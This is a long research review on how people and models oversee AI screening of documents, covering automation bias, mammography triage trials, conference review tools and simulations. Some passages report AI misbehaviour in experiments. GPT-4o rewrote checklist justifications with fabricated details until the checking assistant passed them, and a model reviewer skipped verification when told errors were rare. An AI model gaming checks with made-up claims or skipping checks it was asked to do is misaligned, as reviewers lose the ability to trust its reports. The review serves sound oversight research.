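In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never tested a specific requirement. One participant said that after the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." A reviewer who opens a cleared section with no question in mind is likely to make the same assumption, so the software should show her which questions the model asked and, if possible, what those questions don't cover. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend something similar for coding agents but haven't tested it.

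The study doesn't show how much of the problem the passed checks caused, because no other group reviewed the same faulty code without checks. The defects may have been hard to find anyway. The share that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than other people.

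Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it is right, a scientist who has just caught the model in an error will read the next section more carefully, but one sound section may be enough to make her less careful again.

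### People who give a model too little weight

People don't always defer to software. In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some cases with an AI system's estimate of the probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The reference standard combined the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists.

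The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their performance on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their answers towards the system's estimates, but by less than they should have. Seeing the estimates improved their answers when the system was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

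In the model of decision-making that Agarwal and colleagues use, giving good advice too little weight reduces what people gain from it but cannot by itself make their decisions worse. The harm comes from people mistakenly treating the AI system's estimate and their own impression as independent evidence when both come from the same image.

A scientist can make this error too. Suppose that one in ten sections of a certain type is faulty, and that a strange figure multiplies the odds of a fault by nine. When she notices such a figure, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to 50%. The model then flags the section because of the same figure, so the flag adds no new evidence. If she counts it as separate evidence of the same strength, she will put the probability at 90%. She can also make the error when a section looks sound. If she skims it, sees nothing wrong and notes that the model cleared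 it, she may think it has passed two separate checks, although both missed the same problem.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI system alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. A laboratory could apply this by letting the model choose the uncertain sections and giving those sections to the scientist without the model's score. But the conclusion depends on radiologists having useful information that the system lacks, and on results averaged over common and rare diseases. It doesn't show that a laboratory can safely leave cleared sections unread.

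Reviewers' beliefs about where advice came from can also affect how they respond to it. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which education experts reviewed recommended grades for student work. The recommendations were identical, but some experts believed they came from an AI system and others believed they came from a human grader. When a recommended grade was harsher than the experts thought right, they raised it more if they believed AI had produced it.

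Parker's article gives the difference as 22% but defines the measure loosely, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. A harsh grade resembles a flag, so the result suggests that a scientist may dismiss a model's flag more readily than a colleague's. The article doesn't cover how the experts responded to overly generous grades, which would be the nearest equivalent of a miss.

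### How one screen can cause both problems

In their 1997 review *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They attribute disuse mainly to false alarms, which often occur because designers set the threshold without considering how rare the problem is. In medicine, this neglect of frequent alarms is called alarm fatigue.

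Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how students responded to alarms of different reliability. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if three-quarters were true, they responded to about three-quarters. The laboratory's screen has a precision of 14%, so a scientist who behaved like this would act on only about one flag in seven, and the share of faults caught would fall sharply. A scientist who can read the quoted passage in a minute has less reason to ignore a flag, so a screen with low precision has to make each flag quick to check.

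*Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a 2026 study of medical AI, cites research in which people's trust in an automated system fell quickly after it made errors and often didn't fully recover when its performance improved. It adds that doctors and patients tend to tolerate errors by AI less than errors by physicians.

That seems to contradict the heart-sound trial, where trust hardly fell although the aid became useless. The difference is probably whether people can see the error. A scientist who opens a flagged section and finds nothing wrong knows at once that the flag was a false alarm. When the model misses a fault, she usually never finds out. So she learns to distrust the flags and trust the clearances, whatever the model's real error rates are.

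The laboratory's screen would produce both effects at once. Most of its flags are wrong, which encourages the scientist to dismiss them. She is also encouraged to stop checking, because nearly all of its clearances are right. A general warning to trust the model less would not fix this, since she may already give the flags too little attention. She needs separate figures for how often flags are right and how many faults the model misses.

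### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

One popular remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means using techniques that make people think a problem through. Schlicker and colleagues tested it by randomly assigning half of their participants to classify each heart sound before seeing the aid's recommendation, after which they could change their answer.

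Deciding first did not help. In the last block, the group that decided first was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. The averages and spreads in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore good evidence that the technique doesn't reliably protect people, but weak evidence that it does harm. Amoei and colleagues also cite a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors by medical students. However, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing could reduce overreliance on AI.

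The heart-sound trial supports a different use of people's first answers. These stayed about as accurate as before when the aid got worse, and accuracy fell when people revised them. A laboratory could therefore keep both the scientist's first verdict and the model's, and send disagreements to someone else instead of asking the scientist to reconsider. Amoei and colleagues recommend the same approach for hospitals.

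Whatever its effect on accuracy, deciding before seeing the model's verdict requires a person to read each item, so it can't save reading time in a screen where people read only what was flagged. It is much better suited to an audit sample, where the scientist has to read the sections anyway and the laboratory wants an opinion that the model hasn't influenced.

### Training, reminders and a second person

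Telling people about omission and commission errors helps with only one of the two. In a second experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Some had normal training, some learned that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

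Students who learned about the two errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after normal training. The order to verify everything and the word on the screen made no significant difference. Nothing the researchers tried reduced the number of unannounced events students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

A second person didn't help either, even though both were responsible for watching the instruments. The co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve, which supports Parasuraman and Manzey's view that competing tasks drive complacency. Two scientists who share a screen and a deadline may likewise find little more than one would alone. A second reader who works separately and hasn't seen the flags might still help.

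The pattern makes sense because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to verify. When the aid gives no alert, nothing prompts that person to apply the training. A remedy for omission errors has to give people a reason to look at unflagged items.

### Planted faults and spells without the model

Planting known faults among the cleared items gives people such a reason. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) proposes that organisations do this to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. He offers no data on whether it works, but other experiments provide some support.

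In a 2007 follow-up to the baggage study, Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses of rare targets by interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. People continued to miss fewer targets after targets became rare again. Several other methods failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants learned after three tasks which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did not run checks more often, but they targeted their checks better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every participant received the feedback.

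A laboratory could add 30 planted faults to an audit of 1,500 cleared sections. In the example, the screen would leave about three real faults in those sections, so planting would make faults about ten times as common and give the scientist a reason to stay alert. The laboratory could also use the planted faults to measure her catch rate and correct its estimate of the misses. If she found 15 of the 30, her catch rate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 67%. At that rate, an audit that found no real faults would allow for up to about 75 misses in the pile, instead of 38 if she caught everything.

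The planted faults must resemble faults the model misses, which is difficult for the same reasons as in tests of models. If they are too obvious, the scientist will look reliable and may learn to search only for obvious faults. The laboratory must also record every planted fault, so that none stays in a report that someone later relies on.

A related remedy is to take the aid away from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates operators with a simple neural network, describes the benefit of intermittently returning control to the operator as an established finding. The laboratory would apply this by giving the scientist some sections with no flags and no information about the model's verdicts. Those sections would also show how many faults she finds unaided, which the laboratory needs to know before it can tell whether the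 flags help.

### Evidence beside the verdict

A quotation or explanation doesn't always help a reviewer reject a wrong flag. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians judged short cases of acute respiratory failure, some with help from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, the loss was about 9 points, and the difference between the two losses was small enough to be due to chance.

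Highlighting on an image shows which part a model used, but not whether its conclusion is right. A quotation from a log file is better evidence because a scientist can compare it directly with the claim in the report. But experiments on automated aids suggest that some people who make commission errors don't check all the available information, some notice information that contradicts the aid but discount it, and some look at that information without taking it in. Better evidence mainly helps the first group, by making checking quicker. The coding study had examples of the third group in the five tasks where people produced output that exposed the defect but misread it.

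A model can support a flag by quoting the lines that contradict each other, but it has no equivalent passage to quote when it clears a section. An explanation of why the section is fine could give false reassurance, so a list of the questions and source files the model used is probably safer.

### Accountability and shorter queues

Making people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. In one flight-simulator experiment, telling professional pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared. A laboratory should therefore judge its reviewers by records of what they opened and found, rather than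 ask them how carefully they read.

Time records could help identify reviews that need checking, if used with some caution. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but part of that difference is the time they spent fixing the defect. Still, if a scientist clears many sections in a few seconds each, the laboratory has good reason to check her work.

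No experiment described here directly tested shorter queues, but the evidence on competing tasks supports them. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* also said they checked less when they were in a hurry. A stricter threshold would shorten the queue but cause more misses, so a laboratory should first remove faulty checklist questions and merge duplicate flags. If the queue is still too long, the laboratory can divide the work into shorter sessions and give the scientist time when reviewing is her only task.

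## Trials and simulations of the model and the reviewer together

Reviewers work differently when a model also checks the work, so a laboratory has to test the two together rather than measure the model's sensitivity and a scientist's catch rate separately and multiply them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians scored 74% without it and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Nobody could have predicted the physicians' score with GPT-4 from the two separate scores.

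Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a mathematical reason for this, which is that sensible reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors. In one of Lijo's examples, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, and the chance that she still hasn't found it falls exponentially as she reads. An error costs 10 minutes to fix if she finds it and 600 minutes if she doesn't. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total expected time should check each draft for:

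minutes of checking = 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%)

The 0.85% is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), the error rate below which checking isn't worth her time. If 10% of drafts contain an error, she should spend about 12.3 minutes on each. She then misses 8.5% of the errors, so 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. If a better model makes errors in only 5% of drafts, she should spend 8.9 minutes on each. She then misses 17% of the errors, so 0.85% of drafts still go out with one. A laboratory that had measured her miss rate with the old model would have expected 0.42% of drafts to go out with an error.

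Real reviewers don't know the error rate exactly and won't follow the formula. But the effect it predicts is in the same direction as in the baggage-search experiment, where people gave up sooner when targets were rare.

### A randomised trial of mammogram reading

The strongest randomised evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading directed by an AI system.

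In the trial reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unmarked and could then see marks on suspicious areas. They decided whether to recall a woman for more tests.

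The first four rows of the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The other rows come from the trial's final report, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-directed reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
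| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, mostly because about nine in ten examinations had one reader instead of two. Unlike LeMAJ's projected savings, this figure counts actual readings, but it doesn't measure time. Lång and colleagues estimated that the first 80,000 women's examinations took 4.6 fewer months of one radiologist's work, but they assumed 50 readings an hour in both groups. The saving would be smaller if radiologists spent longer on examinations that nobody else would read.

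Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. Their number is the closest measure a screening programme has of how many cancers it missed, although some weren't visible on the earlier mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on that mammogram.

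The researchers decided in advance that the AI group could have at most 20% more interval cancers than the other group. It had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its target. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 12% reduction, but the interval includes no difference, so the reduction could be due to chance.

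The increase in sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82, against 93 in the other group). Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and others might never have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so every extra cancer found raises it, harmful or not. If the AI group had found only 262 cancers, as the other group did, and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76.2%. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

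A screen for AI-written reports could have the same weakness. If it helps scientists find many more minor faults, measured sensitivity will rise even when they miss just as many serious ones.

### Could the low-risk examinations have gone unread?

At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial did not test rule-out. But Lång and colleagues report the number of cancers found at each risk level among the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

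| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software failed to score another 306 examinations, which went to standard reading. Leaving the examinations with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have cut the AI group's remaining readings by about two-thirds and missed six (2.5%) of the 244 cancers found.

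The true loss could be larger, because the radiologists who found the six cancers knew that these examinations had low scores and had little reason to expect any cancer. The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, and expected this to reduce false alarms on low-risk examinations and misses on high-risk ones.

In Norwegian data, the share of cancers that an AI system appears to miss depends on which cancers researchers count. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* calculates what would have happened if another AI system had cleared the 70% of examinations it rated lowest risk. It would have cleared only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 34.5% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A laboratory that tests a screen only on faults that people have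 already found will likewise underestimate the share of faults the screen misses.

Better software doesn't necessarily close this gap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%.

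*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a Spanish study in which radiologists read about a third of the mammograms and left the low-risk ones unread. The programme found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. This is encouraging for rule-out, but neither figure shows how many cancers were in the unread two-thirds.

### How far the trial applies to text

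MASAI's software classifies images for signs of one disease, which a biopsy can confirm, whereas a laboratory's checklist contains several questions about each section, and experts may disagree about the answers. The trial's readers were also specialists. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 cases a year. They all worked at one centre and used the same AI system, so results might differ even in other screening programmes.

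The trial also had a way to find misses later, which a laboratory usually lacks. A missed cancer that grows will eventually cause symptoms, and the diagnosis goes into a registry, but an invented result in a research report may never be discovered.

*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that AI assistance has improved performance in bounded detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnostic reasoning, where the only evidence is one trial with written cases. Checklist review includes both kinds of work. Checking a figure against a log file is a bounded task, and MASAI gives some reason to expect triage to help with it. Deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion is closer to diagnostic reasoning, so the trial with written cases gives little reason to expect triage to help there.

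MASAI also tested the scores, the marks on images and the change in the number of readers as one package, so it can't show which of them produced the extra detections. A laboratory that copied only the change in the number of readers might not get the same benefit.

### A simulation of food-assistance checks

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a use of language models closer to document review. SNAP is a US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's costs. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff recheck cases before payment.

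The errors in the simulation came from government audits of real cases. A computer program, not a language model, flagged recorded errors at random and added false flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the model would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers would correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors would be corrected. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that 80% of the model's flags would be real and that the model could not detect most errors that leave no trace in the case file, such as income that an applicant never reported.

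Chohlas-Wood compared three approaches in the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6%.

| Approach | What reviewers do | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores only | Search the cases that a statistical model ranks as riskiest | 25 |
| AI only | Check the language model's flags | 19 |
| Combined | Check the flags first, then search cases without flags | 26 |

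Where both reached the target, using risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time as combined review. Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary searches to 80%, the ratio fell to 2.8.

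For a laboratory, the most useful result is that failing to correct flagged errors mattered about as much as failing to flag them. Combined review brought 25 jurisdictions below the target when the model flagged only 60% of detectable errors and reviewers corrected 80% of those, and 24 when the model flagged 80% and reviewers corrected only 60%. AI-only review brought 17 below the target in both cases, because 48% of detectable errors were corrected either way.

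The difference arises because reviewers in the combined approach search only the unflagged cases. They can therefore still find an error that the model missed, but they won't search again for a flagged error that a reviewer wrongly dismissed. Suppose there are 100 detectable errors, each in a separate case, and reviewers have time to search every unflagged case, with a 50% chance of finding each error.

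| Assumption | Errors flagged | Corrected after a flag | Corrected in unflagged cases | Total corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 80 | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Model flags only 60% | 60 | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Reviewers correct only 60% of flagged errors | 80 | 48 | 10 | 58 |

False flags can do similar harm. If the model raises a false flag and misses a real error elsewhere in the case, nobody looks for that error.

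In another version of the simulation, reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases. All 27 jurisdictions then reached the target, though usually at a higher cost. A laboratory could apply the same idea by not assuming a section is sound just because the scientist dismissed its flag.

These results all follow from assumptions and are not evidence that a language model can find payment errors this well. AI-only review reached the target in as few as 14 jurisdictions or as many as all 27, depending only on how broad a range of errors the model was assumed to detect.

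The simulation also never separately varied the share of flags that are real. When 80% are real, reviewers spend about six minutes checking flags for each real error, but they would spend about 36 minutes at the 14% in the laboratory example. They would probably also become less careful, but the simulation keeps their success rate the same however many false flags they see.

### Second models that skip the check

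To save human time, a laboratory might give the reviewer's job to a second model. Lijo tested how such a reviewer responds to information about the first model's reliability. A Claude Sonnet model checked short AI-written briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Some drafts had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so it could check every figure with nine lookups.

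In the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each undetected error as 600. Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which had an error, under three sets of instructions.

| What the instructions said | Drafts with no lookups | Errors that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of drafts have an error (true) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 drafts (0%) |
| 3% of drafts have an error (false) | 29 of 40 | 9 of 40 drafts (22.5%) |
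| 3%, with a warning to treat the figure as unverified | At least 26 of 40 | 7 of 40 drafts (17.5%) |

Only 12 of the drafts had an error, so the reviewer with the false figure let three-quarters of the errors through. Its decision made sense given what it had been told. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check would lead to an average loss of 18 minutes (3% of 600), while a full check takes 27. At the true rate of 30%, the average loss would be 180 minutes.

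The reviewer missed the errors because it didn't look up the lines that exposed them. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the false figure hadn't made it worse at recognising errors. The warning didn't solve the lack of checking. In 26 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

This small test used one model and unusually explicit costs, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in escaped errors runs from 10 to 35 percentage points. The test doesn't show how people would respond to the same information.

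Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found a related problem when models relied on another tool's findings. They asked models to decide whether code had security flaws, and gave them notes from a program that analyses code without running it. In some notes, they inserted a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and in others, a false alarm that an existing check was missing. They compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations.

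The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. In a later test of seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes improved it. A false alarm seems to make a model look for the check and find it, while a false assurance gives it a reason not to look.

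Deepseek-chat could usually detect the false assurances when it had to check them but, as in Lijo's experiment, its main failure was that it didn't check. When asked to verify each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During ordinary reviews, it disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

Instructions to be more sceptical weren't reliable here either. Describing the assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points in one set of code, but the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant in another. Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model checked every claim, and the next received the confirmed claims and a list of those the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance on new code, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from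 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

Both experiments suggest that a laboratory shouldn't show the second model the first model's clearances or track record. It can share the flags, since models seem to check those. If the second model needs to see a clearance, a separate call should first compare it with the source. Software should also select the items the second model must check, because a model left to select them may check none.

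A preliminary test by Liu and Gao suggests that checklists can also make a model less accurate. When deepseek-chat had the notes, it correctly judged both the flawed and the repaired version of 11 out of 30 pieces of code. When the notes came as a checklist to work through, it did so for only five or six, because it called more code safe after finishing the list. The test was small, but it supports having software flag every failed item rather than letting the model give an overall verdict.

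Review by a second model may not be worth its cost, even if that model is careful. When Lijo removed the planted errors, the drafting model made no errors in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet review those drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and improved nothing. But a laboratory has to check many drafts before it can know that review is unnecessary. Finding no errors in 140 briefs shows only that the error rate was probably below about 2%.

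### A decisive test of language-model triage

None of these studies measures how many faults remain when people review long AI-written texts with a language model's flags. A study could measure this by randomly assigning AI-written reports to three groups. Scientists would read every section without the model in the first group, every section with its flags in the second, and only the flagged sections in the third. If the laboratory would never have time to read everything, the study should add a fourth group, in which scientists spend as much time as the third group does, but on randomly chosen sections.

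Random assignment matters because people may otherwise use the model on easier reports or when they are less busy. In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the readers determined whether an examination entered the AI group, so the groups could have differed in other ways. MASAI avoided this by randomising the examinations. Its radiologists also rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. A laboratory could likewise choose each scientist's group at random before each session, so that everyone works in every group and differences in skill even out.

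The reports need known faults, including omissions, contradictions between sections and problems that no checklist question covers. If reading everything unaided catches 60% of faults and reading only the flags catches 72%, as in the laboratory example, the study would need about 245 planted faults per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if results from the same scientist tend to be alike. If 1% of sections have faults, each group would need 24,500 sections to include 245 faults. Planting faults in 5% of sections would reduce that to 4,900, but it would make the scientists more alert than in ordinary work.

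Independent readers should then examine a random sample of sections from every group, without knowing the group or the model's verdicts. The sample must include sections the model cleared and sections where a scientist dismissed a flag. Planted faults show how often the process catches faults of those kinds, but only the independent readers can reveal real faults that the designers didn't think to plant. The study should also run for weeks, so the scientists have time to become complacent.

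Software should record how long each person spends on each section, including time spent on false alarms and on any audit that would continue in normal use. People's own estimates aren't accurate enough. Lijo cites a study by the research organisation METR in which software developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

Before the study begins, the laboratory should also decide how many extra missed faults it would accept in return for the time saved, as the MASAI researchers did with their 20% limit. Lijo compares the two by dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an undetected error. If triage saves 18 minutes per report and lets through three more faulty reports in every 100, it is worthwhile only if each of those three takes less than 600 minutes to correct later.

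## Reports from deployed screening of papers, code and AI agents

Conferences and companies have used language models as reviewers without waiting for a trial of that kind. Their reports give figures on how many people used a tool, how much work it made or saved, what users complained about and whether they changed anything as a result. They seldom show how many problems the tool missed, because hardly anyone rereads what it cleared. Complaints also skew toward false alarms, because authors can object to those but usually don't know when the tool has missed a mistake.

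### A checklist assistant for authors

NeurIPS (2024), a large machine-learning conference, ran one of the first field tests of checklist review. Authors must submit answers to 15 questions with every paper, such as whether it discusses its limitations and reports error bars. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each choice. In 2024, authors could run a draft through an assistant built on GPT-4 before the deadline, and only they saw the results.

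*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes software that called the model once for each question and gave it the author's answer, the justification, the conference's guidelines and the whole paper. The model could therefore compare distant sections, but it had to read each paper 15 times. The software cut papers off after 15,000 words, so the model could report a detail as missing when it was in an appendix.

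The assistant received 234 submissions, and 78 authors answered the survey afterwards. Over 70% of them found it useful, and over 70% said they would revise their paper or checklist. They had chosen both to try the assistant and to answer the survey, so these figures probably make it look better than it is. Even so, the 63 people who answered surveys both before and after using it rated it significantly less useful afterwards. Of the 52 authors who described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 said the assistant was too strict.

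The number of points the model raised may explain some of the second complaint. It typically made four to six separate points per question, or between 60 and 90 per paper. It also made suggestions where it had found nothing wrong. For one paper with no theory, the model agreed that "not applicable" was the right answer to the question about proofs, but still recommended stating the assumptions behind the paper's statistics. A laboratory that wants short queues should stop its model from attaching advice to items it has cleared.

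Authors submitted 40 papers twice, and the differences between versions give some evidence that they changed their behaviour. They changed at least one checklist answer in 22 of these papers and at least one justification in 39. When authors changed an answer, they more than doubled the length of its justification over half the time. These counts cover only changes to the checklist, and a longer justification doesn't mean a better paper. In the survey, 35 authors described specific changes they intended to make, including adding more detail on experiments and data.

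The organisers then tested whether someone could satisfy the assistant without improving the paper. They had GPT-4o rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, for up to three rounds, and kept the best-scoring version of each. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were fabricated. One described hardware that the paper never mentioned, and another gave a placeholder web address for the code. The assistant accepted both, although its instructions were to look for discrepancies with the paper. It also did not read linked content, so it could not have discovered that the code was missing.

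An AI agent's report makes claims about work recorded in its log files, just as those justifications make claims about the paper. If a confident sentence in the report is enough to satisfy a laboratory's checklist, an agent that revises until it passes may learn to write that sentence. Questions that require the reviewing model to check the logs are harder to satisfy this way.

### AI reviews for a whole conference

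*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence went much further for its 2026 meeting. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day for under $1 each, and OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost. The AI reviews did not include scores or replace any human reviewers.

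Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. The responses about AI reviews cover at most 9% of the papers, and respondents may have had stronger opinions than people who didn't answer. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

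One survey question to committee members comes closest to measuring misses. About 49% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. In response to another question, 47% agreed that it had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty finding. These figures don't show how often either happened, since a single example is enough to agree. Committee members could notice the omissions only because people had also read the papers. If the conference had used the AI review to decide which papers people should read, many of the same omissions would have gone unnoticed.

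Only 14% of committee members said the AI review changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 56% said it didn't. The system may have mostly raised small points, or reviewers may have dismissed some important ones. The most common criticism in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly, which favours the first explanation.

A test with planted errors supports the same conclusion. Biswas and colleagues had a language model create 783 versions of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one inserted error. The full system identified 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Its rate was 76% for errors of correctness but only 45% for errors about significance. The stage dedicated to significance had identified 53% of the significance errors, so some findings were lost before the final review. The test measured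 recall, and the full system may also have raised more false alarms than the single prompt.

NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment for its 2026 conference that should give better evidence on how reviewers use a model. Participating reviewers work alone on some papers, with a model on others, and with a model plus structured guidance on the rest. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing how each was produced. Their assessments will show whether reviews written with a model look better to an experienced reader, but not necessarily whether they miss fewer faults.

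### Feedback on reviewers' comments

The best controlled evidence from a live deployment comes from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, where the model checked the reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted feedback independently, and further model calls merged the drafts, removed nitpicking and formatted the result. Reviewers got the feedback about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore it.

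The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 without it as a control group. Reviewers later changed 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% excludes 3,521 selected reviews that got no feedback, mostly because the model classified them as needing none. Even if reviewers changed none of those, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22%, so the feedback made reviewers more likely to change their reviews.

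Another model judged that reviewers took up 17.7% of the system's 69,836 suggestions. Reviewers who received fewer suggestions were more likely to use all of them, although their reviews may also have had simpler problems. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. They saw only reviews in which the reviewer had used more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't describe the average revision. Acceptance rates hardly differed between papers with and without feedback.

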